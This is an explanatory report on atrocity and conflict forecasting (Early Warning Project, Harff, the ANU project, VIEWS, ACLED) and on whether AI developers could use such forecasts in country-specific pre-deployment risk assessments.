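# Using atrocity early-warning research in pre-deployment risk assessment for AI

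## Atrocity forecasting, AI release decisions and the argument that joins them

Atrocity forecasting is the attempt to estimate where large-scale violence against civilians is likely to begin. Political scientists have built models for this since at least the 1990s, mostly for governments and the United Nations, which cannot watch every country closely and need some way to choose which to focus on. AI developers do something superficially similar when they test a new system for dangerous abilities before release and decide, partly on the results, who may use it and with what restrictions. The two fields have developed almost entirely separately. It is an open question whether atrocity forecasting can help AI developers assess risk, and the question matters most for countries where mass violence is a real possibility and a company is about to offer a powerful AI system.

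Such violence has risen sharply in recent years. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counted over 76,000 deaths in 2025 from "one-sided violence", meaning attacks on civilians by governments or organised armed groups. That is the highest figure since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

### What forecasters try to predict

"Mass atrocity" is the broadest term in use and has no formal legal definition. The Early Warning Project, a forecasting programme at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, uses a scholar's description of it as "large-scale, systematic violence against civilian populations". The term usually covers genocide, crimes against humanity, large-scale war crimes and ethnic cleansing.

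Genocide is much narrower. The 1948 UN convention defines it as certain acts, including killing members of a group, preventing births within it and forcibly transferring its children, committed with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. The group must be national, ethnical, racial or religious, so massacring a political party's supporters does not qualify. Crimes against humanity require no intent to destroy a group. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines them as murder, deportation, torture, rape, persecution and similar acts when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on any civilian population and the perpetrator knows of the attack.

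"Mass killing" is a research category, not a legal one. The Early Warning Project counts a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions cause the deaths of at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in a country within a year, and the perpetrators appear to have targeted the victims as members of a group. The armed group can be an army, a rebel force or a militia. Deliberate actions include intentionally starving a population or destroying its medical supplies, if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected widespread death to follow. The targeted group can be ethnic or religious, but it can also be a profession, a social class or the residents of particular villages.

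Forecasters have several reasons to predict mass killing rather than genocide. Genocide is defined partly by the perpetrators' intent, which outsiders can rarely establish in advance. It is also rare, which leaves statistical models few past cases to learn from. The Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* cites the political scientist Barbara Harff, who widened the concept to include political victims and still found only 36 cases worldwide between 1955 and 1997. People also use the word for political ends. French officials began to speak of genocide in the Central African Republic in November 2013, while the Security Council was arguing over what kind of peacekeeping force to send. Pro-Russian separatists in eastern Ukraine accused the government in Kyiv of genocide to justify their own fight. Forecasters can mostly avoid such disputes by publishing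 a risk score for "mass killing" instead of "genocide".

Another difficulty with the word "genocide" arose in Rwanda. Woocher (2007), in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, quotes an evaluation of the warnings before the 1994 genocide. Observers had already applied the term, in its legal sense, to the killing of about 300 Tutsis, so someone who then heard that "genocide" might be coming could reasonably have expected a few hundred more deaths.

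Forecasting only mass killing has drawbacks too, and they carry over to any other use of the forecasts. A campaign of detention, torture or expulsion that kills fewer than 1,000 people is a mass atrocity but not a mass killing. This matters particularly for AI because one of the cases that writers on technology and atrocities cite most often is China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, where the documented abuses are largely detention and persecution. The forecasts also leave out killing by foreign armies. The Early Warning Project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* explains that wars between states have been so rare since 1945 that the mass killings in them are difficult to model. A country's score therefore reflects the danger from armed groups inside it, not the danger from an invasion.

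### Risk assessment and early warning

People often use "early warning" to mean all of atrocity forecasting. Woocher, then at the United States Institute of Peace, split it into separate tasks, which is useful because some are much harder than others.

The first step is risk assessment. An analyst uses slowly changing features of each country, such as its type of government or history of mass violence, to estimate the likelihood of an onset, meaning the start of a new episode of mass violence. These estimates produce a watch list. When Woocher wrote, the UN's office for the prevention of genocide had two full-time professional staff, who could follow only a few countries and needed a way to choose them.

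The next step, monitoring, is harder. Analysts follow events in the listed countries in close to real time and try to judge whether a situation is escalating. Woocher reports that scholars generally agree they are better at identifying states with elevated risk over a period of years than at predicting when killing is about to start, because the immediate triggers are more random and more specific to each case. Analysts also have to warn before the killing begins without warning so often that people stop listening. The watch list helps them decide when to warn, because an ambiguous run of events deserves more alarm in a country with many long-term risk factors than in one with few.

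The next step is to communicate the warning, which Woocher considers the essence of early warning. He argues that failure at this stage can waste excellent analysis and that a single message is almost never enough.

A risk assessment is an estimate of the risk in each country, usually made once a year. An early warning is a timely signal about a particular place, sent to someone who could act on it. A developer planning a launch some months ahead could consult a risk assessment, but an early warning is likely to arrive when the system is already in use, and would help the developer decide whether to change or withdraw the system.

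AI researchers use "early warning" to refer to tests of models rather than assessments of countries, which can mislead a reader who moves between the two fields. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a proposal by researchers from several leading AI companies for an "early warning system" for extreme risks. The system would be a set of tests that show when a model is acquiring dangerous abilities. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety plans, also uses "early warning evaluations" to mean tests of models.

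### Fragile countries and countries at risk of atrocities

Many of the countries at high risk of a new mass killing are "fragile" states, whose institutions cope badly with shocks, but others are states that few people would describe as barely functioning. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks India 4th, Russia 22nd (one place above Somalia), Turkey 25th and China 27th for 2025–26. The project treats the top 30 as high risk, according to its *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*.

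Atrocities are hard to commit. The Oxford researchers Federica D'Alessandra and Ross Gildea note in the Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) that they take personnel and resources, and a capable state has more of both than a weak one. Strong institutions can therefore organise a massacre that weak ones might only fail to stop.

American law blurs the distinction between state fragility and atrocity risk. The Global Fragility Act of 2019 requires the president to choose priority countries partly by their place on "recognized global fragility lists", and gives the Early Warning Project's ranking as an example. A developer who used a list of fragile states to find out where atrocities were likely could easily miss India, the world's most populous country.

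A "high risk" rating also needs a probability beside it. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that the project put India's chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026 at 7.5%. India ranked fourth of 168 countries, and first among those not already experiencing large-scale violence. The forecasters therefore consider a new mass killing unlikely even in a country near the top of the list.

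### What AI developers decide before a release

A pre-deployment assessment is the study of an AI system's risks before its developer releases it or offers it to a new group of users. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, examine what the system can do and how well its safeguards hold up against someone determined to misuse it. The developer uses the results to help decide whether to release the system, where, to whom, in which languages and with which safeguards. A company might launch everywhere at once, hold back one feature, or give vetted organisations access first.

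Much of this work now follows written policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, includes six survey questions on external testing before deployment. The leading policies concentrate on much the same abilities: helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and carrying out AI development autonomously. These are properties of the model, so a test of whether it can help someone make a pathogen gives the same result in Norway as in Myanmar, and assessors have had little reason to consider differences between countries.

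### Who has proposed joining the two fields

The idea that AI bears on atrocity risk dates back to at least 2021, when Milard and Smith wrote *How AI can either exacerbate or prevent genocides* for the Budapest Centre for Mass Atrocities Prevention, using a well-known ten-stage model of genocide. D'Alessandra and Gildea's 2022 paper was more systematic. They examined six of the fourteen risk factors in the UN's standard checklist for atrocity risk and recommended revising the checklist to account for new technology. They also suggested that the checklist and the indicators digital platforms use to forecast crises could inform each other. That comes fairly close to proposing that companies use atrocity research in their own decisions, but they had the removal of harmful content in mind and did not discuss whether or where to release a product.

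*Early Warning in Atrocity Scenarios Must Account for the Effects of Technology*, a later Just Security article by the same two researchers, cautions that the presence of a technology in a country, or even its wide use, does not by itself indicate a higher risk of atrocities. The risk depends on who uses the technology, for what, and whether anything restrains them. They also warn against "tech fetishism", the urge to rebuild the principles of atrocity prevention around each new invention.

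The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025), a background paper for a seminar, focuses on AI that produces text, images and video. It covers the risks of incitement, misinformation and the spread of exclusionary ideologies, as well as possible uses in early warning, counter-messaging and crisis response, and it proposes a research agenda. Most recently, *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026), from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy organisation in New York, called on decision-makers to adopt an "atrocity prevention lens" when writing and carrying out technology policy. That September, the Global Centre took part in a high-level discussion on AI and atrocity prevention with several governments' UN missions.

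Not everyone in this group wants developers to withhold anything. In Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities*, Brittan Heller argues for frameworks for responsible use rather than restrictions on developing generative AI.

The closest working precedent comes from social media. Meta's *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) describes a review, every six months, of which countries have the highest risk of offline harm and violence. The company draws on more than 60 data sources, including the Early Warning Project. Meta has therefore used atrocity forecasts to set priorities by country, but for a service already in use there. No AI developer seems to have published a release assessment that does the same, though one may well consult such forecasts privately.

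### The argument in five premises

The case for using atrocity forecasts in AI release decisions rests on five claims:

1. Forecasters can identify places at raised risk in advance, and well enough to guide decisions.
2. An AI release can change that risk, in ways that depend on the place.
3. Assessors can estimate the effect before the release.
4. Developers can vary the release by country, at a cost they can justify to the people who live there.
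5. A warning will change what the developer does.

The first premise is the one that forecasters have worked on for decades, and it is tempting to treat it as most of the argument. It isn't. A forecast gives the probability of an atrocity as things stand. The developer needs the added risk, which is the difference between the probability with the release and the probability without it:

$$\text{added risk} = P(\text{atrocity} \mid \text{release}) - P(\text{atrocity} \mid \text{no release})$$

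The published rankings contain no estimate of this difference, but they could still help, depending on how AI affects the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a release raised the probability of mass killing everywhere by a twentieth of its existing value. The added risk would be 0.375 percentage points in a country that starts at 7.5% and 0.005 points in one that starts at 0.1%, which is 75 times smaller. The ranking alone would then be very useful to a developer. If the effect depended instead on something that has little to do with rank, such as how well the system's safeguards work in the local language, the ranking would be a poor guide to where caution matters most. A release can also lower the risk, if people in the country use the system to document abuses or counter rumours, which is why the second premise refers to changing the risk rather than raising it. The words "depend on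 the place" matter because, if a release had the same effect everywhere, the developer could fix the problem with one worldwide safeguard and would have no use for country forecasts.

The fourth premise is partly a moral claim. A developer who withholds a useful system from everyone in a high-risk country owes them a reason, because most of them will never take part in violence and some are its likely victims.

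As for the fifth, an AI company is a different setting from the one in which atrocity warnings have usually been given. At the UN, the person who warns and the people who decide sit in separate bodies, and Woocher thought it highly unlikely that the Security Council would let the warner's analysis guide its decisions. Inside an AI company, a warning might reach the decision-makers more directly, but they would also have an interest in launching the product.

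## Lists that rank countries by their risk of mass killing

Statistical forecasting of genocide owes much to a study that the US Central Intelligence Agency commissioned in 1998 as part of a Clinton administration early-warning initiative. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five of them led to genocide or to what she calls "politicide", a campaign to destroy a group because of its political opposition, such as the killing of leftists in Chile after the 1973 coup. She wanted to know what set those 35 apart from the other 91. She compared only countries already in crisis, so her results would not merely reflect differences between unstable and stable countries.

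Six conditions, measured the year before the killing began, best distinguished the two groups. The table gives an odds ratio for each. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 3.5 means the odds of genocide or politicide were 3.5 times as high where the condition was present as where it was absent.

| Condition in a country already in crisis | Odds ratio |
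|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.50 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Little foreign trade relative to the economy | 2.58 |
| Ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Ruling elite with an ideology that justifies persecuting some category of people | 2.55 |
| Severe political upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

Harff put the probability of genocide or politicide at 2.8% for a country in crisis with none of these conditions, and at 90% for one with all six. She then made a watch list by counting the conditions in countries with armed conflicts around 2001. Iraq had all six; Burma, Burundi and Rwanda had five; India had two; and Nigeria had none.

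The model classified 74% of past cases correctly, but Hazlett (2011) concluded in *New Lessons Learned?* that it needed adjusting before it could produce a usable forecast. It also applies only to countries already in crisis, so anyone planning further ahead needs a list that includes countries at peace.

### How the Early Warning Project makes its list

The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, has ranked countries by their risk of mass killing every year since 2014. Its staff keep their own record of mass killings and use public data compiled by others for everything else. They use a variable only if the data are updated regularly, cover nearly every country and go back to at least 1960. They also try to avoid data whose compilers may have been influenced by knowing that a mass killing followed, because that would make past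 killings look more predictable than they were.

More than 30 variables meet these conditions. The Early Warning Project's set for 2025–26 includes population, region, infant mortality, economic growth, coup attempts in the past five years, deaths in battle, past and ongoing mass killings, government censorship, and bans on political parties. Many of the political variables come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks experts to rate conditions in each country.

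The staff then put the data into a form the model can use, following the rules in the Early Warning Project's *Data Dictionary* (2022). They take the logarithm of battle deaths, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. They code political killings as "yes" only where V-Dem's experts judge that the state kills opponents systematically and that top leaders typically approve, and as "no" for any lesser degree of political killing or none.

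Next comes logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}, \qquad z_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik}$$

Here $i$ stands for one country in one year, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that a new mass killing will begin there within the two-year forecast period. The $x$ values are the country's data, each $\beta$ is the weight on one variable, and $\beta_0$ is the value of $z_i$ when all the variables are zero. The weighted sum $z_i$ can be any number, and the formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A one-unit rise in a variable multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. Harff used the same method, and her weight for an earlier genocide was 1.22, so $e^{1.22}$ gives the 3.39 in the table.

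The difficulty is in choosing the weights. One or two new mass killings a year since 1960 add up to only about a hundred cases. With more than 30 variables, it is easy to find weights that fit those cases closely by accident and then predict badly, a problem that statisticians call overfitting. The project guards against this with "elastic-net" regularization, which penalises large weights. In its standard form, the computer looks for the weights that make this expression as small as possible:

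$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_{j}|\beta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j}\beta_j^2\Big]$$

The part before the plus sign measures how badly the probabilities fit the $N$ historical country-years, where $y_i$ is 1 if a mass killing followed and 0 if not. It grows when the model gives a low probability to a killing that happened, or a high probability to one that didn't. The rest is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With $\lambda$ at zero, this is ordinary logistic regression. The sum of absolute weights, $|\beta_j|$, pushes the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero, which removes them from the model. The sum of squared weights shrinks large weights and tends to spread weight across variables that overlap, such as censorship and freedom of discussion. $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1, sets the balance between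 these two penalties.

Finally, the project applies the weights to the latest year of data for every recognised state with more than 500,000 people. This produces a probability for each of 168 countries, and the project ranks the countries by that probability.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) shows how much one variable can affect a country's estimated risk. Bangladesh ranked 13th, with a 4.9% chance of a new mass killing in 2024 or 2025. If V-Dem's expert ratings had recorded systematic political killings approved by top leaders, Bangladesh would have ranked 6th, at 8%.

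The scores change a good deal between editions, which complicates any rule that depends on them. In the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* (2018), the top country had about a one in four chance of a new mass killing, and Cameroon, in 17th place, had a 7.2% chance. Five years later, the highest score was Afghanistan's 6.5%, according to Landau's *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment*. A company that closely reviewed every country above 7% would have had at least 17 to review in 2018–19 and none in 2023–24, although the actual risk is unlikely to have fallen that much.

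Ranks can also jump from one list to the next. South Sudan went from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 lists, although the data on it had barely changed. The Early Warning Project attributed the jump to minor changes in the model, which can have large effects on ranks when a model uses many variables to predict a rare event. A year later South Sudan was outside the top 30 again. Landau treats a high rank over several years as a strong sign that a country deserves attention, and a developer could reasonably do the same.

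### The 2025–26 ranking and its Australian counterpart

Myanmar, Chad and Sudan lead the 2025–26 list, followed by India with an estimated risk of 7.5%. The Atrocity Forecasting Project at the Australian National University predicts a different event, so comparing its list with this one is one way to see how much such results depend on the forecasters' choices.

The Australian project forecasts the onset of genocide or politicide as Harff defines them. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), in *Genocide Forecasting*, report that an onset occurs in about 0.5% of country-years, compared with 1.8% for civil wars and 6.2% for coup attempts. Partly because onsets are so rare, they forecast over five-year periods, in which an onset is more likely than in a single year. They published the 15 countries at highest risk as a group.

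Their model resembles logistic regression, but it lets some variables have a curved effect. For example, risk could peak somewhere between full autocracy and full democracy instead of rising steadily from one to the other. The model includes slow-moving features such as infant mortality and ethnic divisions, as well as three that can change quickly, which are upcoming elections, conflict in neighbouring countries and the use of guerrilla tactics.

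The Atrocity Forecasting Project has since shortened its forecast period to three years. *The Forecasts* (2024) lists the project's top 15 countries for 2024–26 and five more "at substantial risk". The table shows where the Early Warning Project's top 15 for 2025–26 appear among those 20.

| Early Warning Project rank, 2025–26 | Country | Atrocity Forecasting Project rank, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
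| 1 | Myanmar | not in top 20 |
| 2 | Chad | 14 |
| 3 | Sudan | not in top 20 |
| 4 | India | not in top 20 |
| 5 | Burkina Faso | not in top 20 |
| 6 | Pakistan | 2 |
| 7 | Afghanistan | 1 |
| 8 | Nigeria | 5 |
| 9 | Yemen | 7 |
| 10 | Guinea | not in top 20 |
| 11 | Niger | not in top 20 |
| 12 | Indonesia | not in top 20 |
| 13 | Ethiopia | 15 |
| 14 | Democratic Republic of the Congo | not in top 20 |
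| 15 | Iran | 6 |

Only seven countries are in the top 15 of both lists, and Chad is the only one of the Early Warning Project's first five on the Australian list. The lists agree more when the comparison extends to the Early Warning Project's top 30, which includes 12 of the Australian top 15 and 14 of all 20 countries on the Australian list. If 20 countries were drawn at random from the 168, only about four would be in that top 30. But the two lists don't independently confirm each other, because both models use population, infant mortality, ethnic divisions and records of earlier violence.

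The lists disagree partly because their definitions differ. Harff's definition requires a government, or a contending authority in a civil war, to have a sustained policy intended to destroy a group. Her case list leaves out the killing of Igbos in northern Nigeria in 1966 because the government was not complicit. A massacre of more than 1,000 people by militias acting without official backing could count as a mass killing for the Early Warning Project but not for the Australian project. This may partly explain why India is fourth on one list and missing from the other. Harff's definition is also broader in one respect, because it sets no minimum number of deaths. She counts the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran as genocide, although that number is below the Early Warning Project's threshold.

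The absence of Myanmar and Sudan is more surprising, since both were on the Australian list for 2021–23, in 8th and 11th place. Most likely, they are missing because forecasters who predict onsets often leave out countries where they consider a genocide already under way, as Harff did with Sudan and Angola in 2001. The Early Warning Project keeps such countries on its list and estimates the chance of another mass killing.

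The age of the data also matters. The 2025–26 ranking uses data for 2024, but the Australian forecasts use nothing later than 2022, so they don't reflect the war that broke out in Sudan in April 2023. A country's rank can also change when researchers revise the record of past killings. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th in the 2024–25 edition, largely because the Early Warning Project decided that a mass killing by Islamist groups had begun there in 2019.

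A developer's choice of list therefore matters a great deal for India, Myanmar and Sudan, but little for Pakistan or Afghanistan. An assessor who wants to know about massacres by any armed group, with or without intent to destroy a people, has good reason to prefer the Early Warning Project's definition.

### Predictors and causes

Harff described her six conditions as causal factors and drew policy advice from them. She argued, for instance, that ties to the world economy make elites less likely to target minorities. Later forecasters have been more cautious. Goldsmith and Butcher write that their article is only about how best to predict genocide, not about what causes it.

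The Early Warning Project illustrates the difference between a predictor and a cause with the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets individuals complain to a UN committee when a state violates their rights. Countries that have not accepted the treaty are at higher risk of mass killing, so knowing whether a country has accepted it improves the forecast. But persuading a government to accept it would not necessarily make anyone safer, because governments that accept outside scrutiny probably differ in many other ways from those that refuse it.

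Infant mortality can help predict mass killing without doing much to cause it. It is one of the main reasons for Chad's high score in the 2024–25 edition, but Harff found that it made no difference to the odds of genocide or politicide once a country was already in crisis. Infant mortality seems to identify poor countries where civil wars are likely to start, but to have little to do with whether a war turns into mass murder.

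Forecasters can also drop a predictor when others provide the same information. In 2018–19, restrictions on men's freedom of movement were among the main reasons that the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Afghanistan and Egypt topped the list. The 2025–26 set of predictors does not include that variable.

This limits what a developer can do with the Early Warning Project's online tool, which lets users change a country's data and see the new score. Suppose an assessor feared that an AI system would help a government censor its critics. Entering a worse value for censorship would show how the model scores countries with that level of censorship, but not how much risk the AI system would add.

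### Killings that a score leaves out

South Sudan is the clearest example of a country with a modest score where mass killing is already happening. It ranked 86th in 2023–24, when the project counted two mass killings there as ongoing since 2013, one by the state and one by other armed groups. Its low rank reflected only the model's estimate that another mass killing was unlikely to begin.

Even a high score is easy to misread in a country where mass killings are already under way. Myanmar's 10.1% in the 2024–25 edition was the estimated chance that a new perpetrator would emerge or that an existing one would target a new group. Three state-led mass killings were in progress at the time, one of them since 1948. The Early Warning Project thought the government might be unlikely to target new groups because it was already targeting so many, and it identified the country's other armed groups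 as a possible source of a new episode. A developer who took 10.1% as the overall danger to civilians in Myanmar would greatly underestimate it, so any assessment also needs the project's separate list of ongoing mass killings.

The forecasts also leave out killings by foreign armies, which is a harder problem because no companion list covers them. They exclude the Russian army's killing of civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killing of civilians in Yemen, and civilian killings in the war between Israel and Hamas. The project makes an exception only where a foreign force coordinates the killing closely with the government of the country where the victims live. Ukraine is not in the top 30 for 2025–26. If a company were deciding whether to sell an AI system to an army that might use it abroad, the scores for the army's own country and the country it might invade would both miss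 the main risk.

Even for the killings that the model covers, the list relies on old data. The 2025–26 list came out on 15 December 2025, when almost half of its two-year period had passed, and it used data for 2024. A company that consulted it before a launch in November 2026 would have been relying on data nearly two years old. The previous edition likewise did not reflect the violence against protesters in Bangladesh in 2024 or the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria that December. Users can enter a known event such as a coup by hand, but they have to know that they need to do this. Even up-to-date data may miss much of what is happening in places that governments close to observers, such as Xinjiang and parts of Myanmar.

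For AI, the most important omission is probably dangerous speech, which makes its audience more willing to accept or take part in violence against a group. The Early Warning Project names it as a factor that might improve the forecast but has no data that meet its standards. Its variables for censorship and freedom of discussion measure whether people are free to speak, not whether they are calling for a massacre. Harff's measure of elite ideology comes closer, but it classifies what a country's rulers believe and would not register a sudden increase in propaganda.

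Speech is also the most plausible way for a chatbot or an image generator to affect the risk. If such a system made incitement in Ethiopia easier to produce and more persuasive, for example, Ethiopia's score would not change until the effects appeared in something the project measures, such as deaths in battle. The score would then rise only in a later edition of the list, perhaps after the killing had begun.

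## Monthly conflict forecasts and analysts' checklists

Yearly rankings are not current or detailed enough for some of a developer's decisions. They can't show whether a country has become more dangerous since the last ranking, which of its provinces are violent, or who would be likely to do the killing. Monthly forecasts and analysts' checklists fill some of these gaps. The forecasts estimate how much violence to expect over the coming months, and where. The checklists help an analyst judge from current evidence whether someone in a particular country has the motive and means to commit atrocities, and whether preparations have begun.

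### How VIEWS forecasts battle deaths

PRIO and Uppsala University publish a monthly forecast called the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It gives the expected number of battle deaths in each of the next 36 months for every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 kilometres on each side. The January 2025 forecast used data up to December 2024, according to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so its data were much more recent than those behind the Early Warning Project's list.

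The data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose researchers record the date, place and estimated deaths of each violent event. They sort the events into three types. State-based conflict is fighting between armed actors, at least one of which is a government. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised armed groups. The third type is one-sided violence against civilians. VIEWS currently forecasts only state-based conflict.

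ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) explains how an earlier version of the model worked. The team first added up deaths by month for each country and each square. Between 1990 and 2020, 87.5% of country-months and 99.6% of square-months had no deaths. In country-months with fighting, the median was 28 deaths but the mean was 173, because a few months had far more deaths than the rest.

The team then gives the computer information that might predict the next month's total. Recent violence is the most useful, and one way to measure it is with a "decay function":

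$$\text{recency} = e^{-t/\alpha}$$

Here $t$ is the number of months since violence last killed at least five people, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the influence of that violence fades. If $\alpha$ were 12, the value would be 1 in the month of the violence, 0.37 a year later and 0.14 after two years. Other predictors include population, political institutions, fighting in neighbouring countries, drought, protests and the topics that newspapers cover. For example, news about Burkina Faso was mostly about civilian life and sport in January 2017, but armed conflict was the leading topic by April.

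Some of the models split the problem into two parts, because whether violence breaks out at all may have different causes from how deadly it becomes:

$$\text{expected deaths} = P(\text{any deaths}) \times E(\text{deaths} \mid \text{any deaths})$$

Finally, the team combines many models into one forecast. For country-level forecasts, it trained the models on data for 1990–2012, used 2013–2016 to decide how much weight to give each one, and tested the combination on 2017–2020.

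A forecast of expected deaths can hide the risk of a massacre, which is what an atrocity analyst is looking for. Suppose one district has an 80% chance of violence that would kill five people, and another has a 2% chance of violence that would kill 200. Expected deaths are four in both, but only the second district is at risk of a massacre. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, PRIO researcher von der Maase (2025) argues that finding places with a low but real risk of extreme violence may be more important than finding those where minor violence is almost certain. VIEWS also publishes probabilities, but its thresholds of 25 deaths in a country in a month, or one death in a square, are too low to distinguish a massacre from a skirmish.

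For 2026, PRIO reported forecasts of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, 4,300 in Sudan, 2,000 in Pakistan and 1,900 in Nigeria. One advantage of these forecasts over the Early Warning Project's ranking is that they include wars between states, such as the one in Ukraine. The figure for Sudan had more than doubled in a month, a change that a yearly list could not have shown. But that forecast used data only up to October 2025, when a paramilitary group captured the city of El Fasher and began killing its residents. If the increase reflected those events, the forecast responded quickly to the violence but did not predict it.

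The squares also look more precise than they are. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows that VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, but only seven squares exceeded that number. This is weak evidence about VIEWS in general, because the paper presents a rival model and the example covers one border. It is still a reason for a developer to treat the map as a guide to regions and not to individual towns.

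VIEWS has a good record of identifying the deadliest wars (seven of the top ten countries in 2024). The British, German and Canadian governments use it for internal planning, but PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the team rarely learns how they use it, because the subject is politically sensitive. The exception is a project with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, which aims to feed the forecasts automatically into decisions about preventing food crises. An AI developer could set up a similar system, in which a sharp rise in a country's forecast triggers a review of the developer's safeguards there.

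### Why battle deaths are a poor stand-in for atrocities

Battle deaths include soldiers and can include civilians who die in the fighting, but they exclude people killed in deliberate attacks on civilians. *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (Paola Vesco and colleagues, allAfrica, 2026) reports UCDP's estimate that fighting in Sudan killed more than 10,000 people that year and attacks on civilians killed at least 60,000, mostly in El Fasher. A perfect forecast of battle deaths would have left out about six-sevenths of these deaths.

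An analyst can't correct for this by multiplying battle deaths by a fixed number. In Sudan, about six people died in attacks on civilians for each battle death, while the figures in Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) imply about one such death for every two battle deaths worldwide. The ratio also changes over time. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that deaths from one-sided violence worldwide rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025.

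Rwanda is an even more extreme case. UCDP records close to 500,000 deaths from one-sided violence there within a few weeks in 1994, in a country that covers only seven squares on the VIEWS map. None of these deaths would count as battle deaths. Killings of citizens by a government with no armed opponent don't count either, however many there are.

The ViEWS team argued in 2022 that state-based conflict is the most frequent and deadly of the three types, and that the other two often happen in the course of it, so a forecast of one often serves as a forecast of the others. Using state-based conflict forecasts as a stand-in is reasonable for judging where civilians are in danger, but much less so for estimating how many will die or for judging the danger in countries at peace.

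Forecasting attacks on civilians directly is possible but harder. VIEWS did so between 2018 and 2021 and plans to resume. Von der Maase compared VIEWS's 2020 model with his own neural network, which treats monthly maps of past violence like frames of a film and predicts the next frames. He scored both on "average precision", which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the places where violence occurred above the places where it didn't. The scores below are for squares in Africa over a 36-month test period.

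| Model | State-based conflict | One-sided violence |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| VIEWS 2020 | 0.272 | 0.138 |
| Von der Maase's network | 0.304 | 0.162 |

Random guessing would score about 0.005, so both models predict one-sided violence better than chance, but they scored only about half as high on it as on state-based conflict. Some of that gap may reflect how rare such attacks are, because rarer events tend to produce lower scores on this measure. But the network's performance was also most erratic from month to month on one-sided violence, and von der Maase concludes that the network had difficulty finding stable patterns in such sparse data.

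The historical counts are uncertain. ACLED, a conflict monitoring organisation, recorded about 19,000 deaths from political violence in Sudan in 2025, while UCDP recorded more than 70,000. allAfrica attributes much of the difference to counting rules. ACLED counts only deaths that it can link to a specific incident, and takes the lowest figure when sources disagree. UCDP also accepts totals for a longer period or a wider area, which makes a large difference in a place like El Fasher, where communications were down and many killings have no known date. A model trained on ACLED's counts would therefore learn from far fewer deaths in Sudan than one trained on UCDP's.

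### Forecasts based on events, news and elections

ACLED's forecasting tool, the Conflict Alert System (CAST), predicts the number of violent political events rather than deaths. ACLED's *Conflict data* describes forecasts for every country over each of the next six four-week periods. These suit a developer who wants to know whether the coming weeks are likely to be unusually turbulent. They are less useful for judging the scale of killing, because an event count doesn't distinguish an attack that kills two people from one that kills hundreds.

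Models that rely on past violence also have little data to use in a country that has been peaceful. conflictforecast.org uses newspaper text to address this. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, describe monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 squares, aimed particularly at predicting sudden outbreaks of violence in peaceful places. The approach depends on journalists being able to report. Von der Maase adds that newspapers concentrate on national events, which makes them a weaker guide to local ones. The forecasts are for armed conflict, so they have the same limitation as VIEWS when the danger is a one-sided massacre.

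Elections are easier to plan around because their dates are usually known well in advance. The Electoral Vulnerability Index, from the Kofi Annan Foundation and its partner UpSight, rates national elections in 2026 and 2027 by the likelihood of violence. The foundation's *Introducing a new tool to Predict Election-Related Violence* ranks the 2027 elections in Equatorial Guinea, Tajikistan, Nicaragua and Burundi highest, followed by Russia's 2026 election. The foundation says the index is meant to identify elections that need attention, and cautions that it does not predict inevitable violence.

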